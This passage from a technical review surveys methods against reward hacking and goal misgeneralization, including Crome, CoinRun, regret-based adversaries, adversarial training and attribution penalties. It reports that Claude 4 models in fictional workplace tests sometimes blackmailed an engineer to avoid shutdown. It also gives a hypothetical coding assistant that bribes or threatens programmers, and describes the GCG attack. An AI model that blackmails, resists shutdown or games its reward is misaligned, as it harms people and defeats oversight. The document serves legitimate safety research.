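The method has a safety weakness because it assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own question. A dangerous answer can therefore be labeled the better one in a new pair just because it is on topic, and a safe answer and an unsafe one can be labeled a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering such pairs with a separate safety model.

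### Crome: one attribute at a time

RRM's extra pairs mostly train a model to recognize whether an answer is on topic, and do little to teach it which of two on-topic answers is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that teaches this distinction by adding label-changing edits written by a language model.

First, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) reads a question and its two answers. It names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer and gives each a weight. For a question asking for a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then lists specific things that would raise or lower each attribute. For accuracy, these include correctly explaining how greenhouse gases trap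 heat.

Next, the language model rewrites the answers, changing one attribute at a time. It upgrades the rejected answer and degrades the preferred one, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the version that is better on the changed attribute should be preferred. In the global warming example, the version with degraded accuracy includes the claim that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". Five attributes and two answers give ten new pairs. The language model then checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.

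Crome also adds ties. It takes two answers, which may be an original pair or an answer and its edited copy, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

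This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore penalizes a reward model for giving the longer of two useless answers a higher score. The final step, a filter like RRM's, discards pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well.

The experiments started from about 60,000 preference pairs, so ten rewrites of each would make 600,000. Human editors would have cost $390,000 at the 65 cents per edit that Kaushik and colleagues paid. A language model makes the work feasible, but Srivastava and colleagues still list the cost of generating the data as a limitation at very large scale.

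### Benchmark gains and ablations

The table compares three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model. RRM and Crome used training sets of similar size. The held-out column gives accuracy on new pairs from the same source as the training data. The reWordBench column covers RewardBench questions altered in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. The researchers rebuilt that benchmark from its published description because its data were not available.

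| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench: chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench: safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench: average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

All three models score about the same on held-out pairs, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would see no reason to use Crome. The models differ on other data, where Crome's largest gains over RRM are in safety and reasoning. In those areas, two answers can look alike but differ in one important respect, and the edits isolate that kind of difference.

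Crome's average gain over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points across three base models and two training methods, but it did worse than RRM on hard chat questions in three of the six comparisons.

Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of tie, and every version with ties did better than one trained on the upgrades and degradations alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The best results on reWordBench came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style, then labelling the two as equal.

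Crome's results also depend on which language model writes the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome still beat RRM with the weaker editor, but a good part of the gain seems to come from the editing model's ability to identify what makes an answer better.

A further experiment is relevant to gaming. A chatbot wrote up to 32 answers to each harmful request, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chatbot complied with 39.4% of the harmful requests when Crome picked from 32 answers, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary model. When Crome picked from only two answers, the figure was 32.2%. Picking from more answers led to more harmful answers under all three reward models, and Crome reduced the effect only slightly.

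### When an edit changes more than one thing

Crome depends on changing one attribute of an answer and leaving the others alone, which is difficult in ordinary prose. Making an answer more complete, for example, usually makes it longer. The preferred answer in the pair is then also the longer one, so the edit can reinforce the length proxy that the designers want to remove.

The global warming example in the Crome paper shows how easily this happens. To make the preferred answer less clear, the language model deleted the explanations of how each cause leads to warming. But its own list for completeness includes those explanations, so the edit also made the answer less complete, as well as shorter. To make the answer less concise, the model added filler, including a sentence about cleared forests reflecting sunlight. The sentence before it says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, so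 the wordier answer contradicts itself. Both edits passed the automatic check. The check rejected one of the ten edits, which was meant to make the answer more concise but dropped the table's header row.

In these two cases the label is still correct, since the original answer is better than the damaged copy, but the reason for the label becomes uncertain. A reward model could learn from the wordy copy that contradictions are bad, that filler is bad, or both.

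Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing one feature of an answer also changes others, and they use ties to address this. When an answer and its edited copy are paired with an unrelated question, every difference between them is irrelevant, so the designers don't need to know what side effects the edit had. If edits for completeness tend to add length, for example, the same pairs are reused as ties, in which the longer answer is rated no higher.

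This works only if indifference on unrelated questions carries over to related ones. Suppose a reward model's score is g × length, where g is 1 when an answer is on topic and 0 when it isn't. Both answers in every tie then score 0, so the loss on ties is as low as it can be, but the model still prefers longer answers when they are relevant. Only other pairs can rule out this model, such as those in which filler makes an answer worse. The improvement from adding ties suggests that some indifference carries over in practice, perhaps because ignoring length everywhere is easier for a network to learn than ignoring it only when an answer is off topic.

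Ties between answers with matching content avoid this loophole because both answers address the real question. That may be why they did best on reWordBench, the benchmark that most directly measures indifference to irrelevant changes. But the researchers found that the rewritten answers did not match the content exactly, so in some of the "ties" one answer was actually better. Simple paraphrases can also introduce such differences.

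Under the paper's mathematical guarantee, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant features, even when nobody has identified them. But the proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one relevant attribute and no irrelevant features.

### Successors in 2026

One later method, *DynaCF* (2026), deals with imperfect edits by replacing free-form rewriting with fixed rules, which make simple substitutions in surface cues and preserve the main content of the preferred answer. It uses the results to reweight the training examples, and an example with no valid edit keeps its original weight. These rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they only cover cues that someone has written a rule for, much as the human editors' habits limited which cues they changed.

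*RewardExplainer* (2026) is a method for explaining what a reward model responds to. It has a language model find the passage that contains a feature, then add or remove the feature. Its evaluation compares this approach with a plain request for the same edit and with random changes. Two language models score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it made the intended change and preserved the rest. One of them also wrote the edits, which could make its scores too high.

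Other researchers have moved away from editing. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) filters irrelevant information out of the reward model's internal representation. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer alone. A low reconstruction error suggests that the answer addresses what the user asked. During reward-model training, an added term pushes the scores of two answers further apart when the preferred answer has the lower error than when it has the higher one.

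The decoder learned from 20,000 questions with four answers each. The answers to each question share a topic but differ in style, so style is little help in reconstructing the question. Its error was lower for a human-preferred answer than for a restyled copy 87.7% of the time. Adding the decoder's signal raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. Crome's gain over an ordinary reward model was larger, but its training data were different, so the figures don't show which method is better.

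The decoder cannot replace preference labels. It did no better than chance at separating preferred answers from rejected ones, since both usually address the question. It also gives poor scores to refusals of harmful requests, because they contain little of the request. Lu and colleagues therefore turn the signal off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount.

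## Varying the training environments and letting an adversary choose them

Rewriting one example at a time works for film reviews and preference pairs, but a reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed list of examples because it produces its own experience by acting. Designers can change the environment instead. They usually write a program that generates the training levels, so they can choose which features vary between levels. Some of those levels can then serve as distinguishing cases, with the reward taking the place of the label.

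The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs has ranged from about 1% to about 10% in experiments so far. Some methods need far fewer because they use an algorithm to search for levels the agent handles badly.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2022 on CoinRun, the platform game that Armstrong and colleagues later used to test ACE. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

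These tests could not distinguish running right from heading for the wall, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a component that learns to predict future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore produced two proxies, neither of which involved the coin.

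Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents and varied how often the coin appeared in a random place. Random placement in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, made the agents much less likely to miss the coin in tests, and higher percentages helped further. Probably fewer than 2% of levels penalized running right, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's path. If the agents ran into displaced coins as often as Armstrong and colleagues' simple script, which collected over half of them, fewer than 1% of the training levels were distinguishing cases.

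Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of almost 100 million training levels. When the coin was always at the end, their agent also learned to run right, and in tests it earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

### Why more levels did not help

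CoinRun generates new levels so that agents can't succeed by memorizing them. The layout, obstacles and enemies all vary, but none of this variety affects whether the coin is at the end. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing cases, and let D be the average reward that an agent loses on those levels by pursuing the proxy goal. Averaged over all training levels, the advantage of the intended goal is

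α · D.

If the coin is always at the end, α is zero, and a hundred million new layouts leave it at zero.

General variety may even have made the failure possible. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained without one tend to memorize action sequences and fail altogether in new levels. The varied layouts taught the CoinRun agent to navigate new levels, and it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

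Sometimes the feature that needs to vary is the presence of a threat rather than the position of an object. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that hits it. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields scored well. In tests of 200 steps, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem, because the agents then experienced a world without monsters.

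Varying the right feature may not be enough if it varies too little. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in generated mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because D stays small when the region is small. An agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese and loses little by the detour.

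In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. "Go to the corner unless there is cheese nearby" roughly describes this behaviour, and following that rule would have scored well in training.

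The agent seems able to see the cheese even when it fails to reach it. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked the cheese's location. Changing one of the 32,768 activations there was often enough to send the agent to a place with no cheese. Moderate variety in training had given the agent a second goal without removing the first.

### Unused tools in safety training

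Language model training can also lack variety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to avoid harmful behaviour. Nearly all the environments used for this training were ordinary chats without tools. In later tests, the models acted as agents in fictional workplaces and sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which had worked well enough when people used the models mostly for chat.

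To test whether more variety would help, the researchers trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixtures of environments. The basic environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or none. The augmented environments kept the user's message but added definitions of tools the model could call and used longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

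Adding these environments to the mixture made the model improve faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant" when presenting the experiment, but their introduction says such training substantially reduced misconduct. The system prompts and tool definitions changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much the tools contributed. Still, the result shows that adding environments can help safety training carry over to agent tasks, even if none of the added environments requires the model to act as an agent.

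### Regret, and two theorems about it

In all these experiments, people decided what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when an adversary, meaning an algorithm that works against the agent, chooses the training levels. Its aim is to maximize the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, then its regret is

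G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by 0.999 for each step after the first. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best possible return is 0.98. A mouse that sits in the corner gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. If walls block every path to the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so its regret is 0. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore looks for levels where the agent could have done better.

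An adversary that only minimized the agent's return would choose impossible mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this and found that, in most runs, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it drew from. The agents did not learn to solve ordinary mazes.

Their two theorems compare ordinary training with training against a regret-maximizing adversary. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing cases. On each of these levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. On all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

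Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. In practice no optimizer is perfect, so suppose that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem puts a figure on the risk already described: if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies fully pursues the proxy goal in deployment and has

V(π, deployment) < max V(π′, deployment) − βC.

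The proof constructs such a policy, one that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. The policy loses nothing on the ordinary training levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. This is within the tolerance, so training can't exclude the policy.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, in which training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The adversary can choose any mixture of levels in response to the policy. Suppose again that training may produce any policy within ε of the best on this measure. Every one of these policies then satisfies

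V(π, deployment) ≥ max V(π′, deployment) − ε.

This bound does not depend on α, β or C. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture, so regret in deployment can't exceed the worst-case regret. A policy that can see the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in deployment.

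### A case with numbers

Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the optimizer tolerates a 2% loss, so α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. The best possible return is 1 on every level. In deployment every level is distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy goal costs half the return. (In the theorem's terms, β = 1 and C can be any value just below 0.5.)

The average training return of a policy that pursues the proxy goal is

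0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.995.

It loses 0.005 in training, a quarter of the optimizer's tolerance, but 0.5 in deployment. The table shows how the result depends on the mixture of levels.

| Distinguishing levels in training | Training loss from pursuing the proxy | Within the 2% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 4% | 2% | Yes, just |
| 10% | 5% | No |
| 100%, chosen by the adversary | 50% | No |

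With a fixed mixture, the designers would need either more than 4% of levels to be distinguishing or an optimizer with a loss tolerance below 0.5%. The adversary can choose the distinguishing levels. Any policy that survives minimax training with a 2% tolerance earns at least 0.98 in deployment.

The first theorem shows only that a bad policy could pass. Ordinary training may still find a good one, depending on which goal is easier to learn. The second theorem is a guarantee, but it assumes an ideal adversary. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion. It can also weaken if the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, because two levels may then look identical but require different actions, so no policy can be optimal in both.

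### Random levels and adversarial levels in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games. For ordinary training, they used domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which domain randomization began to produce the intended behaviour.

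| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The required share depends partly on how noticeable the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent received the dish's position through six input channels and the cheese's through one. When the researchers reduced the dish's channels to one, domain randomization became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

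They compared domain randomization with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One, robust prioritized level replay, samples random levels and estimates the agent's regret on each. It keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels and trains the agent on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the rare levels with displaced cheese have high regret, so they stay in the store and the agent keeps training on them. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, which can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

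In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret values did best, working in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At the smallest share, domain randomization, which samples from the fixed mixture, would see only about 16 distinguishing levels out of about 1.6 million in the corner game with the paper's settings.

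Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level. In the keys game, the researchers found this by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests, which would be impractical for most real tasks. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This estimate worked less well, and in the keys game ACCEL did worse with it than domain randomization did. The distinguishing levels in that game had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. Because its highest return on these levels was low, the estimated regret was small, and the adversary chose these levels too rarely.

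Good average results could also hide failures. The researchers tested agents in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and found that an otherwise successful agent failed when the cheese was in certain places.

A training run in the corner or dish game took about 40 minutes with domain randomization and 80 minutes with the regret-based methods, on the same graphics processor. Using the extra time to train on more random levels works less well. In the dish game, longer training eventually made domain randomization work when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With a smaller share, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

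### Adversarial training of language models

Researchers use a similar approach on language models, called adversarial training, in which they search for inputs on which a model fails and then train the model on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early project that trained a language model to detect descriptions of injuries in text written by another model. People tried to write passages that would fool the detector, first unaided and later with software tools, and a program paraphrased passages that had already worked. The researchers then trained the detector on the results. The aim was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure, and the paper acknowledges that this depends on whether the attacks cover enough of the possible catastrophic inputs.

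In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the human attackers with an algorithm and measured the effects across model sizes. They adapted language models to classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and repeatedly changes them to make the model give the wrong answer. A spam email with gibberish at the end is still spam, so the attack searches among edits that preserve the correct label for those most likely to cause an error.

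In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new texts and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round took more. The total was still small compared with the original training. In one test on spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the original training cut the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to under 10%.

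Attackers can also use more computation. At every model size in the study, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but none of the models reached that point.

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added gibberish in a different way. When the attack inserted the gibberish 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the attack put it at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable, though each model went through this last test only once because it required so much compute. The models seem to have learned something closer to "ignore gibberish near the end" than "judge the email by its content".

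The main risk of training on the cases that an adversary finds is that the model may learn to handle those cases and little else, while its high score on them makes the problem look solved. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, where training on scenarios close to a misconduct test improved results on that test but not on held-out audits. Evaluation awareness adds to this risk.

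A minimax adversary is meant to prevent such narrow learning by switching to whatever the model still gets wrong. Howe and colleagues' attacker adapted to the current model in every round, but it could only add text at the end. The second theorem would apply to attacks at the beginning only if the adversary could have chosen them in training.

### If the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. This assumption is easy to meet in a maze, where a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In less artificial tasks, the reward is more likely to be wrong in the corresponding situations.

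An adversary can make such an error much worse. In the numerical example, suppose the reward is mistaken on the distinguishing levels, which are 1% of the total, and gives 1 for pursuing the proxy goal there but only 0.5 for pursuing the intended goal. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere still averages 0.995 in training, so ordinary training could produce it. But a regret-maximizing adversary that uses the same mistaken reward would calculate a regret of 0.5 for that policy on the distinguishing levels, and would concentrate on them until the policy stopped pursuing the intended goal there. The second theorem still holds, but it guarantees a high score on the mistaken reward.

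The reward doesn't have to be wrong on all the rare levels for this to happen, because an adversary that searches widely for high regret tends to find any mistakes in the reward. This could be useful if people examined the levels it chose before training on them, since high regret on a level points to a fault in either the agent or the reward. They would then have to decide which was at fault, and that requires the same judgement about the intended goal that the designers failed to put into the reward.

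A hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues shows how hard this judgement could become. A coding assistant learns from programmers who compare its proposed changes and merge the good ones. Its intended goal is to write useful changes, but it learns the proxy goal of getting people to click "merge". The two goals lead to different behaviour once the assistant can bribe or threaten the programmers. A reward based on their approval would then reinforce the proxy goal in the case that was supposed to rule it out.

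### If nobody can build the cases

Minimax training also requires distinguishing levels to be available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by removing them from the training distribution. ACCEL failed when its edits could move walls but not the cheese, but it produced the intended behaviour when an edit could put the cheese anywhere in the maze.

The designers didn't have to tell the algorithm that "go to the corner" was a rival goal, which is an advantage over writing counterfactual examples by hand. But they still had to make the position of the cheese adjustable, because the adversary can only search for bad combinations among the features that designers allow to change.

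Designers can overlook ordinary cases. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" A generator that varied the number of unknowns between one and three would not have exposed this behavior.

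For systems in the wider world, the list of fixed features has no clear end. Shah and colleagues' examples include the absence of a major world war and a plentiful supply of clean water. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and models that generate whole environments for training in a very wide range of situations. They also expect more capable AI to make better adversaries, which could find or create rare cases that today's methods miss. Better adversaries would help with cases that a simulator can represent, but the agent would learn from false consequences if the simulator got them wrong.

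Some cases that distinguish one goal from another appear only once an agent has become good at its task. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was still clumsy, there were always plenty of trees, so chopping faster always earned more points. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" called for different behavior only when the agent became skilled enough to clear the forest. It did so, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent destroyed the forest for good and could not learn from the mistake.

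## Penalizing reliance on the wrong features

Designers who can't build or label distinguishing cases may still know that part of the input is irrelevant. For example, some chest X-ray classifiers have learned to diagnose pneumonia partly from hospital tags on the images, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) note in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. A radiologist can mark the tag as irrelevant without finding any X-rays on which the tag and the diagnosis disagree. An attribution penalty uses these marks as a training signal without changing the images or labels.

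### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The best-known attribution penalty comes from Ross and colleagues, who also used it in their search for alternative explanations. For each training example n, an expert supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if input feature d is irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

L = −Σ y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ1 · Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ2 · Σ θ_i².

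Here ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The λ1 term is the attribution penalty, which sums the squared input gradients of the model's log probabilities over the features marked irrelevant. The λ2 term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights θ.

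The loss shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features but doesn't enlarge those of relevant ones, because small gradients everywhere can be appropriate when a model is confident about an example, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues also chose to discourage the model from using features marked as irrelevant, rather than delete those features, because the expert's masks may be imprecise.

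The penalty strength λ1 is hard to set. Designers usually try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same misleading feature, a model that relies on it will score well there too. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant λ1 = 1,000. Changing it by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the model did no better than guessing.

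One test of the loss used "decoy" digits, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 times the digit, so a model could identify the digit from the shade alone. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When a mask marked the squares and the loss penalized reliance on them, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares.

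### The same penalty as noisy data

In a linear model, this penalty is equivalent to a particular change in the data. Take the earlier two-weight model, which predicts a·x1 + b·x2, and add fresh random noise ξ to x2 each time the model sees an example, without changing the label y. The noise has mean zero and variance s². If e = a·x1 + b·x2 − y is the error without noise, the expected squared error is

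E[(e + b·ξ)²] = e² + 2·e·b·E[ξ] + b²·E[ξ²] = e² + s²·b².

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. Since b is the gradient of the prediction with respect to x2, the remaining term is a gradient penalty of strength s². Adding 1 or −1 to x2 with equal probability would therefore have the same effect as the penalty of 1·b² that raised the prediction on the distinguishing case from 0 to 0.76.

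Flipping x2 in a fraction p of the examples has a further effect. The expected squared error becomes

(a + (1 − 2p)·b − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)·b².

The last term again penalizes b, but flipping also makes x2 less useful for predicting the label. When p is one half, x2 is useless and training drives b to zero. The penalty alone left b at 0.08, because x2 was still informative and weight decay favoured using it a little.

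For a general model f, small noise adds approximately

s² · [(f′)² + (f − y)·f″],

where f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of the prediction with respect to the noisy feature. In a linear model f″ is zero, so the equivalence is exact for noise of any size. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for small noise the curvature term can also be dropped for neural networks, because at the minimum the predictions match the average label closely enough for the term to vanish. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a recent version of the result, for models that fit their training data.

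### Flat at the training points, steep in between

A neural network can satisfy the gradient penalty and still depend heavily on the irrelevant feature, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the irrelevant feature, x2, is always 1 or −1, and a network predicts tanh(10·x2), an S-shaped curve that climbs from almost −1 to almost 1 as x2 passes zero. The prediction depends only on x2, but the curve is so flat at x2 = 1 and x2 = −1 that the squared gradient there is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

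Adding noise with a variance of 1 to x2 would change its sign in about 16% of examples and raise the mean squared error by about 0.6. In a linear model, the noise and the penalty would raise the loss by the same amount. Here the two amounts differ by nearly fourteen orders of magnitude. Flipping x2 would also expose the problem, because the squared error would be 4 on every flipped example.

Heo and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions that is easier to analyse than neural networks. Even if the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the prediction can still vary with that feature elsewhere unless the whole function is very smooth. Strong weight decay can make a network smoother, but it also weakens the network's response to the relevant features.

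Their alternative is to make larger changes to the marked features and train the model to give the right answer anyway. For each image, an algorithm searches for the change that increases the model's error the most. This is close to adversarial training, except that the expert's mask limits which parts of the image can change.

Perturbations can fail when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the best linear model puts D/(D + K) of its weight on the irrelevant features. With K = 10, that share is 9% for one irrelevant feature and 99% for 990, because the model can recover the label by averaging many noisy copies of it. By the equivalence above, a gradient penalty of strength 1 on each irrelevant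 feature would give a linear model the same weights.

In neural networks, the two methods failed in different ways, and combining them usually worked best. In a harder version of the decoy digits, the misleading patch took up half the image and could be on either side. An ordinary network got 15% right, one trained with the gradient penalty got 73%, one trained on worst-case perturbations got 68%, and one trained with both got 97%. The gradient penalty alone suppressed the response to the patch but also weakened the response to the digit. Training on perturbations alone preserved the response to the digit but did not fully remove the response to the patch.

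In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalize the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example, not just the gradient at the example itself. On decoy digits, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing digit from 85% with the original penalty to 95%. On film reviews with an artificial misleading cue, accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 83%, although results varied widely between runs. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to reach the steep part of the curve, which in the tanh example means changing x2 by about 1.

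### A comparison with added counterexamples

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested five explanation losses, as well as training with added counterexamples, on the same images. The study is now mostly of historical interest because the networks were small by current standards and the known shortcuts were patches that a person could outline.

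Four of the losses penalize attribution to the marked region, each calculating it differently. The first uses input gradients, as Ross and colleagues did. The second uses GradCAM, which is based on activity in a late layer of an image network. The third uses influence functions, which involve second derivatives of the loss, and the fourth uses contextual decomposition, which tracks a region's contribution through the network layer by layer. The fifth loss, HINT, rewards attribution to the relevant region. To make counterexamples, the researchers copied the training images, randomized the pixels in the marked region and kept the labels.

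Two data sets, one of digits and the other of clothing, had decoy squares in the images. The third contained real photographs of skin lesions, in which a coloured patch beside the lesion was a known misleading cue for a benign diagnosis. The table gives test accuracy, and the time needed to train on the digits.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Time (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
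| Ordinary, images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 s |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 s |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 s |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 s |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 s |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 s |
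| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 s |

On both decoy data sets, the input-gradient penalty and the counterexamples brought accuracy back to roughly the level of a network trained on data without the squares. Training with counterexamples took about twice as long as ordinary training because they doubled the data, while training with the input-gradient penalty took five times as long as ordinary training.

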